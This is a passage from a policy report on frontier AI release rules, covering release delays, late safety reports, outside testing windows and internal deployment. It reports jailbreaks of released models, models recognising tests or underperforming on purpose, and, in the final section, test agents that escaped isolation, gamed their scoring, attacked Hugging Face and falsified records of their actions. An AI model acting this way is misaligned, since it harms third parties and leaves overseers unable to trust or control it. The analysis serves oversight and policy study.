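Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The four criteria are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon technique is accurate, the technique would score low on at least the first criterion. A scale like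 this could make future decisions more predictable, but it does not bind the government.

Some legislators also wanted proper rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* prefers legislation because the next administration could easily undo anything this one does by executive action.

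### The unpublished August framework

The White House announced that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not reveal its contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

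Most of the reported details come from unnamed people briefed at the August meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access during the 30 days. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible.

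Testing a nearly finished model is better, but it leaves the company less time to fix whatever the testers find. The executive order allows contact much earlier, during development, so a developer could ask about the model's status then and hand over a later version for testing.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. The order made no such exception. The risks alone would suggest treating open models more strictly than closed ones, because a company can't withdraw published weights as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The exclusion is easier to defend if closed models reach dangerous abilities first, since testing them would then warn the government about what open models will soon be able to do. Testing closed models would not help if a company published the weights of a model that was itself at the frontier.

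Critics have objected more to the secrecy of the rules than to their contents. Chris McGuire, a security expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "baffling" that the rules for such an important technology should be both secret and voluntary. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders could not learn the criteria, which companies were taking part or which partners would get early access. Smaller developers also have a commercial reason to complain. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' fears that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that by September a coalition from left and right was asking the government to publish the rules.

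The government has some reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the questions were published, a company could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn from them what to look for. But the government could still publish the procedure, including which models qualify, who decides and how long the partner stage can last.

### Releases since July

On 21 July, after the June interventions but before the framework was ready, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The announcement shows that a third large developer was cooperating, but it does not show what officials found or whether Google changed anything as a result.

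Outsiders will find it hard to follow later reviews. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Because neither the framework nor the test results are public, outsiders who see a company launch a model in stages can't tell whether the government asked for the delay or the company chose it.

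In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work with a 120-day deadline. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

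## How much do timing rules slow releases?

Of the rules described so far, only China's filing and, for companies that take part, the US federal review can make a company wait for an official before releasing a finished model. How much that wait delays the launch depends on what the company would otherwise have been doing in the meantime.

### One model under every rule

Suppose that on 1 February 2027, when all three state laws are in force, a large developer plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Training ends on 1 May, and staff start using the model on 10 May. A few partner firms, one of them in the EU, receive it on 1 July for use in their own businesses. The public gets it on 1 August, and a much stronger version follows on 1 October. The company has signed the EU Code, takes part in the federal review and, unusually, also serves the public in mainland China.

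| Date | EU, for a Code signatory | California, New York, Illinois | US federal review (voluntary) | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: training planned | Notice by 15 February, safety framework by 15 March | Nothing for this model | Company may ask whether the model will qualify | Checks on training data |
| 1 May: training finished | Lighter tests at points the company chose | Nothing | Nothing | Company can begin its safety tests |
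| 10 May: internal use | Possibly another lighter test | Periodic summaries on internal use | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 July: limited release | Full assessment finished; Model Report due, or about 22 July with an interim report | Transparency report | Government access from 1 June at the earliest | Probably nothing for a small trial |
| 1 August: public launch | Nothing new if the model is unchanged | Nothing new if the model is unchanged | Nothing further | Filing completed |
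| 1 October: update | New full assessment and updated report | New report if the change is substantial | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished | In-house reassessment, possibly a new filing |
| Wait for an authority | None | None | Up to 30 days | About two months, on Beijing's average |

The EU imposes the most duties and the earliest ones, but neither the EU nor the three states make the company wait for a reply before release. The February and March deadlines fall before the company has anything to release. The company must finish a new assessment and report before releasing the October update, but the European Commission's Code then gives it five business days to share the report with the AI Office. Officials may therefore first see the report up to a week after customers get the new version.

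For the federal review and the Chinese filing, a wait delays a release only if it is longer than the time the company had already left between having a version to submit and releasing it:

D = max(0, W − G)

D is the delay, W is the wait for the authority, and G is the gap between the first version the company can submit and the planned release, all in days. The table below uses waits of 30 days (the maximum under the executive order), 60 days (roughly the Beijing average) and 90 days (the window in the order's earlier draft). The company submits the model on 10 May and has the update ready ten days before release.

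| Planned release | Gap (G) | Delay from a 30-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release, 1 July | 52 days | 0 | 8 days | 38 days |
| Public launch, 1 August | 83 days | 0 | 0 | 7 days |
| Update, 1 October | 10 days | 20 days | 50 days | 80 days |

A month's wait need not delay a new model, because its developer has other work to do before the launch, but it usually delays an update. The draft order's 90 days would have been much harder to fit in than the final 30. To keep the limited release on 1 July, the company would have had to hand over the model on 2 April, a month before it finished training.

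The table assumes that the authority accepts the version from 10 May. US officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves less time for assessment before launch. A Chinese filing also covers the service, including filters that may not exist in May. If the company could not file until 1 July, a 60-day procedure would end on 30 August, and the public launch would be 29 days late.

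The federal review could also cause disruption that launch dates don't reflect. Companies reportedly have to limit their own employees' access during the 30 days, so staff who had worked with the model since 10 May might lose access for most of June.

### Time spent testing

A careful developer would use much of the time between 10 May and 1 July for testing even if no law required it. Suppose it would have tested for 40 days anyway and the EU's full assessment takes 50. The Code then adds ten days of work but no delay, because 50 days still fit before the limited release. A less careful company that would have released the model after a week of tests must wait another 43 days.

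Both companies could say that they spent 50 days on compliance, but the rule changed much more for the second, which spent an extra 43 days on testing. The rule is meant to cause that extra testing. A fair estimate of how much a timing rule slows releases should count those days separately from days when a company has finished its tests and is waiting for an official to read the results.

The Chinese procedure seems to involve more waiting than testing. If a reviewer needs five minutes per answer, checking the 1,000 answers that people must review takes about 83 hours, or roughly a week for two people. The refusal tests and data checks add to this, but a large company could still finish well within two months.

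The EU's rules include some protection against paperwork delays. The extra 15 business days for a Model Report are meant to make it easier to put a model on the market. The European Commission also promised in its *General FAQ* on these models that, from August 2025, the AI Office would work closely with companies that follow the Code so they could launch models without delay. For the first year, the office would treat a signatory that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith.

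EU rules could cause a longer delay if the company has misjudged when its model goes on the market. According to the Commission, a model can count as on the market once its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If the internal use on 10 May counted, the company would have only nine days after training to finish the full assessment. If the assessment takes 50 days, staff could not start using the model this way until 20 June.

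### Which models reached the EU late

The most useful measurements come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It compares the availability of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

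These percentages correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI examined the causes of 68 cases, so it presumably counted the two markets separately. Using public sources, it tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, including a lack of computing power, limited language support and products that were not ready.

Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, singled out the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented a release.

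However, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, after the count ended. GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. So companies were able to launch on time after the notification and assessment duties began, though some may have done so without fully complying.

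The averages also combine companies with very different rates. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. In 2024 it said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama model in the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to The Decoder, the decision came during a dispute with data protection authorities over training on European users' data.

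The gap between US and EU releases was small for the best models. GovAI found one case in which Europeans had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. That model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, reached the EU as a web app 71 days after the United States, but developers in both places could build products on it through the API from the same day.

Some delays arose without any rule on frontier models. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Meta's social media app Threads opened in the EU on 14 December 2023, more than five months after its US launch on 5 July. Euronews (2025) said privacy concerns were the probable cause. Threads is not an AI model, so a product can be delayed in Europe for months even when the AI Act doesn't apply to it.

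In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the Commission's interpretation of the law would require it to open users' data to other assistants without essential protections. It also said the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual introduction over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the DMA stopped it from launching new products (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

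Whoever is right, the AI Act is unlikely to explain the delay. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* promised Europeans the same assistant on Mac computers and Apple's headset, and the AI Act's rules for a model don't depend on the device it is used on. Europa Press' *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"* (2026) reported that Apple and the Commission were still looking for a way to launch it on phones on 1 July.

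The Siri dispute also shows why a company's own explanation for a delay is weak evidence. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe that technology companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are only being careful. A company that dislikes several European laws has a reason to blame one of them for a delay that would have happened anyway. GovAI had to rely on public sources, so it may have counted some of these delays as regulatory.

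### How the waits compare

The delays in China and the United States are easier to connect to an authority, but each figure measures something different.

| Case | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU | 71 days | From US to EU availability |
| Threads in the EU | 162 days | From US to EU availability |
| Generative AI filing in Beijing | About two months, previously four | Average reported by the city |
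| Fable 5 | 19 days | From withdrawal to return |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | From partner preview to public launch |

The Beijing figure is how long the procedure takes, so a company that files while still developing its product faces a shorter delay. Fable 5 lost all 19 days, because customers already had the model when the government intervened. OpenAI had its own reasons for a gradual release, so the government may have caused only part of the 13 days.

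A company can face delays in several places for the same product. Apple also kept Siri AI out of mainland China, citing regulatory requirements, according to TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026). Announcements like this do not show how much of a delay is spent waiting for officials and how much is spent changing the product.

US decisions can also delay access in Europe, as they did when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide in June. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. The Commission can make its own rules faster or simpler, but it has little influence over US export orders.

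### What a month means when releases are frequent

Suppose a company releases four models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. At that pace, it would release about 30 a year. The effect of a fixed waiting period would depend heavily on whether the authority could review several of the company's models at once.

| Wait for each model | Newer models ready by the time it comes out | Releases a year if reviews overlap | Releases a year if the authority reviews one at a time |
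|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 days | 2 | 30 | 12 |
| 90 days | 7 | 30 | 4 |

These figures assume that each model would otherwise have come out the day it was ready. If reviews overlap, customers still get as many new models, but each arrives one or three months later. If the authority can review only one model at a time, the company has to skip most of its releases or combine them. So a large staff at the authority could matter as much as a short deadline.

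The number of models that need review could also grow quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU Code. They had expected only about five to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk duties, but warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years. A backlog would delay launches under an approval rule, while in the EU officials would read reports late.

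Counting every release overstates how much timing rules have to slow releases, because many new models are smaller or cheaper relatives of another one. The EU Code already allows for this. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Anthropic's Claude, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. An authority with a waiting period could likewise review the strongest model and allow the others to be released without a separate review.

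Updates are harder to fit into a fixed waiting period. Suppose the company in the example released a new version every two months and each one had to wait 90 days. The version planned for 1 October would come out on 20 December, about a month after the next one was ready. The company would probably save up changes for larger updates, so the authority would have fewer versions to review but more to test in each.

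A wait can also keep customers exposed to a known problem. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that if the next version fixes a security flaw, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month. Small companies may have to take engineers off other work to work around it. A sensible review rule would therefore let urgent fixes through immediately and check them afterwards, though somebody would have to make sure companies did not label new capabilities as fixes.

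A month's delay to a new model would probably matter little to most business customers. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, George Ng, the technology chief of a content moderation company, expects a limited effect because companies already have highly capable models for everyday tasks such as reviewing documents. He thinks delays may matter more to users in cybersecurity and defence. Hayes and colleagues add that if all customers wait, none falls behind the others unless a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner.

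Developers have more to lose, especially if the review is voluntary. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day, and only one submits its model for a 30-day review. The other has a month to win customers. If the review were compulsory, both would wait, so each would lose less from the delay. Large companies can cope with a review more easily because they have bigger security teams and can afford to earn nothing from a model for a month.

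### What launch dates can't show

GovAI compared European launch dates with American ones, so its method can't detect a delay that affects both. If a company holds back its worldwide launch for two weeks to finish the EU's full assessment, Americans and Europeans get the model on the same day, and the measured gap is zero even though the EU's rule delayed everyone. Such a rule could also discourage a company from building a product at all, which would leave no launch date to compare.

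The UK comes closest to a control group for the AI Act, since its data protection law is similar to the EU's but the Act does not apply there. The difference between 11% and 7% amounts to about 15 releases over eight years. But most of that period came before the Act's duties for these models began, and GovAI attributes the difference to stricter enforcement of data protection in the EU and slower guidance on what the law required. It also found that delays became less common over time. Companies may have become better at compliance, or regulators may have clarified the rules, but the figures can't show which.

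The American and Chinese cases have no control group either. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have launched GPT-5.6 without the government's request. Developers may also hold a model back because they lack the chips to serve millions of users, or because its safeguards aren't ready, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos-class models. Or they may launch early to get ahead of a competitor. The Chinese authorities publish the names of services that complete filing, but not when each company applied or had hoped to launch.

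A government could learn much more about how much its reviews delay releases by recording three dates for each model: the submission date, the company's planned release date and the actual release date. Companies would have some reason to give an unrealistically early planned date, so officials would need to ask for it at the start of the review and compare it with what the company had told its partners.

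## Is the assessment complete on launch day?

Developers sometimes launch a model before its safety report is ready. More often they publish the report on time, but after only a few weeks of outside testing, and users keep discovering what the model can do long after launch.

### Late and missing reports

Before 2026, American developers published safety reports because they had promised to or because their competitors did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes publishing test results in a "model card" or "system card" as common practice, but some of the largest companies were late. Google told Fortune (2025) that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but a week later, on 9 April 2025, it still had none, although the model was already in use. OpenAI published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the product. In July 2025, Elon Musk's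 company xAI released Grok 4 without a card. According to another Fortune (2025) article, xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. SB 53 did not apply to any of these releases because it only took effect in January 2026.

The clearest late report since then came from the same company, now called SpaceXAI. Axios reported that it launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. *Model Drop*, published the next day by the newsletter handyai, noted that there was no model card yet, although xAI had eventually published one for Grok 4. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law.

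Whether SpaceXAI met SB 53's deadline depends partly on facts that outsiders don't have. The law only covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and SpaceXAI had not published Grok 4.5's parameter count, so outsiders couldn't estimate its training compute in the usual way. The company may also have published the required information elsewhere on its website. But if the law covers Grok 4.5 and the risk summaries first appeared in the card, the company published them late.

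Six days without a card matter more when models are replaced quickly. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 12 August as the date Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version, reached the EU market. That was 35 days after Grok 4.5 launched, so Grok 4.5 had no card for about a sixth of the time between the two releases.

There seems to be no industry-wide count of how many days after launch these reports appear. The nearest equivalent is a count of a different document, the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that about a third of the summaries were missing. These summaries contain no safety tests, and the Commission could not fine developers for omitting them until the month the count was published. Even so, many developers apparently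 ignored a publication duty for up to a year, although anyone could check whether they had complied.

California relies on that kind of outside checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the work to journalists, whistleblowers and an Attorney General who suspects a violation. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, does much of the public checking, and it made both the complaint about Grok 4.5 and the complaints about OpenAI described below.

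### Reports that came out on time

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it launched in February 2026. It had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Its safety framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

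OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, as it explained in the system card. Its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

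That last criticism is fair, because a clarification published on launch day comes too late for anyone to challenge it before people use the model. But the criticism may not help in court, because SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish even a material change to its framework.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published a new framework for regulators that committed it to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation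 of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The September complaint looks stronger than the February one, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. The older framework also has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so it can't fully replace the new one. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

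Other developers could have similar disputes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of these still lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who decides. If a framework doesn't define a passing result, nobody can tell from the report whether the company finished its assessment.

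### How long outside testers had

The disclosures collected by miclchen include the length of many outside tests, though many companies don't disclose how long testing lasted. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
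| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

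Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. None of the periods in the table is that long. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received a first version on 10 July 2025, exactly four weeks before launch, and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before launch.

Short access can also prevent a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

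A short period of outside testing doesn't show that the whole assessment was short, because the developer's own staff usually have access to the model first. Developers rarely disclose how long their staff spend testing.

Testers can find some problems quickly. Before GPT-5.6 launched, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber abilities "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety, and OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release. Other problems go undetected through thousands of hours of testing, as did the bypass that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5.

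Extra staff can speed up some of this work, since ten people can try ten times as many attacks in a week as one. They help less when a tester has to invent a new kind of experiment, run it, and find out why the results look strange.

### Why results change after launch

Suppose breaking into a company's network takes five steps, and the model completes each step 70% of the time in the launch-day test. A single attempt at the whole attack then succeeds about 17% of the time (0.7^5). The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 50%, so the model passes.

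A month later, a user connects the same model to better tools and writes clearer instructions, and its success rate on each step rises to 85%. The user can also try again after a failure. The chance that at least one attempt works is:

P = 1 − (1 − s^5)^k

Here s is the success rate on each step and k is the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Launch-day setup (70% per step) | Better tools and prompts (85% per step) |
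|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 44% |
| 3 | 42% | 83% |
| 10 | 84% | Over 99% |

The model is the same in every cell. Two modest changes, better tools and two more attempts, raise its success rate from 17% to 83%. The formula assumes attempts are independent, which exaggerates the effect of repetition, because a model that fails at one step may fail there every time. Careful testers allow many attempts and use the best available tools, but they can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

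A tester's choices can change a score even more. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. In the first version of its model card, SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0%, because Opus had refused to do the tasks. The 20 July revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) raised the Opus score to 78.1%, because SpaceXAI had switched to other developers' own published figures and, where possible, to results without safeguards. The revised score is much closer to what Opus could do if someone got past its safeguards.

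The revision probably also introduced an error. It lowered the scores of Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 on a web search test from about 85% each to 38.4% and 40.7%. These are exactly the two models' scores on an unrelated database test in the card, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong place. A report written in a hurry can contain mistakes that have nothing to do with the model.

Developers also modify models they have tested, as SpaceXAI did when it fine-tuned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. They largely decide for themselves whether the new version needs its own report under California law.

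A model's users can change after launch even if the model doesn't. Grok 4.5 was first available mainly through programming tools, office software and an API, and SpaceXAI planned to add it to its consumer apps and the social network X later. People using it there may ask for different things from the programmers who had it first, but California would not require a new report just because they were added.

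Widespread use will also reveal failures too rare to show up in testing. After GPT-5.6 launched, several people reported that it had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. If a failure like this happens once in 100,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while ten million user sessions would produce about 100 cases.

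Large numbers of requests help attackers too. SpaceXAI reported that when testers used jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. At that rate, it would answer about 73 of 10,000 such requests. The real figure could be lower if SpaceXAI blocks jailbreaks as it discovers them, or higher if attackers find better ones.

### Tests that a model can recognise

More testing before launch helps less if the model can tell a test from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its tests. It cautioned that seeing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should also consider the evidence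 that the model recognizes tests.

Suppose a model takes some forbidden action in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and never takes the action in those. In 1,000 tests, it fails to recognise 100 and takes the action in about two of them, so the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the real one. With only 300 tests, there is a 55% chance that the testers never see the action. If the model could not recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.2%.

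To correct the measured rate, the testers would need tasks that look more like ordinary work, or records of what the model did in real use. Running the same tests for another month would not correct it. The testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this only works if the model writes down that it has noticed.

Test recognition mostly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. A model that writes a working attack in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less informative, because the model could have done badly on purpose.

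### What each kind of rule can catch

Under an approval rule, the authority decides once, before launch. If it had approved the model in the network example at 17%, the approval would still stand when users reached 83%, unless the authority could reopen the case. In China, companies appear to handle most model updates in-house, so the original filing may describe a model that customers no longer use. The advantage of an approval rule is that the authority can ask for another test before release, but this helps little if the file sits in a queue for the whole waiting period.

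A review window gives assessors a set amount of time if the developer provides all of it. The 30 days in the US executive order include about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU Code's 20 and seven times what the UK institute had for Opus 4.6. But a voluntary window can be shorter, and it also ends before most users have tried the model.

A publication rule gives the developer a reason to test briefly. Each extra week of testing delays sales, SB 53 sets no minimum testing period, and a more thorough test might produce a result that the company would rather not publish. But developers also have a reputational reason to test more. OpenAI and Anthropic invited outside testing long before any American law required developers to report on it, and a company that relies on business customers would not want to explain why it skipped tests its competitors had done.

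Readers could judge these reports better if developers gave the dates of their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report tests, includes a timeline from testing to publication of the results. It also covers whether testers used a different version from the released model and whether the developer left any tests out. A state could check this information only if it had people able to run or examine the tests, and Ziosi argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

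Developers who must keep assessing a model after launch can catch risks from better tools, new versions and rare failures, but by then people are already using the model. If a developer discovers in the fifth week after launch that its model can carry out a serious cyberattack, it can restrict access on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened. The EU reduces this problem by also requiring Code signatories to finish a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

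The EU Code's six-monthly updates alone would often come too late. Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 after five weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the public launch of GPT-5.6. For models replaced this quickly, the updates required when the safety case weakens matter more, but they depend on the developer looking for problems after launch and admitting what it finds.

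## What must be assessed when a model is used only inside the company?

After a public launch, users find failures that the testers missed. A model in internal use has no outside users to find them, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Most launch rules do not yet apply to it. The laws that cover internal use mostly require the developer to assess the risk itself and send officials a confidential summary.

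### Harm before anyone outside has access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025), an early account of the problem, describes how companies might use their most advanced models in-house and argues that AI researchers understand these models less than any others. It also acknowledges that outsiders knew little about what companies actually did.

The simplest danger is theft. The public version of a model has filters and is trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can close abusers' accounts. A thief who copies the weights of an unreleased "helpful-only" version gets a model without these protections, and the developer can't switch off the copy. Banks and utilities may also have had no chance to use the model to repair their own systems.

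AI agents can also take actions that nobody authorised. A company may let its own agents do things it would never let a customer's agent do, such as changing experimental code. Employees can often rewrite an agent's instructions or connect it to other tools, so one careless or malicious employee can give it a harmful goal. Kwon and Casper argue that when agents call on other agents, no single checkpoint, such as a filter on requests or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk.

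A developer can also use a model to build its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, by Matteo Pistillo, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on the company's Gemini models. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made training those models more efficient. OpenAI set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028.

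Faster research leaves less time to notice problems, but the speedup is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, but this does not mean that research goes ten times faster. If coding takes up 40% of a 180-day project and a model makes coding five times faster, the project still takes about 122 days, because the other work takes as long as before.

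A fault in one model could also affect the next. If a model writes training code, grades its successor's answers or helps to test that successor, a hidden fault could influence the new model before anyone finds it, and withdrawing the old model would not repair the new one.

### How long staff have a model first

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, so staff were using it by mid-March at the latest. Anthropic then gave access only to selected organisations. The public first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June, at least 11 weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

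Other intervals have been longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* says that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly in 2023. The paper also cites a METR report on February and March 2026, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. This average measures the lead in capability, so an individual model may spend more or less time in-house.

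It can be hard to say when internal use begins. During the late stages of training Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots for provisional use, and more people used them over time. A rule that requires an assessment "before internal use" would need to specify whether that means before the first engineer tries a snapshot or before much of the company relies on it.

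### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to selected partners and became available to the public on 9 July. Another was a model that OpenAI used only internally and described as "highly persistent".

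OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow an attack, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, not stealing the answers.

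The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Some also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is worrying because a company relies on such records to find out what its agents have done.

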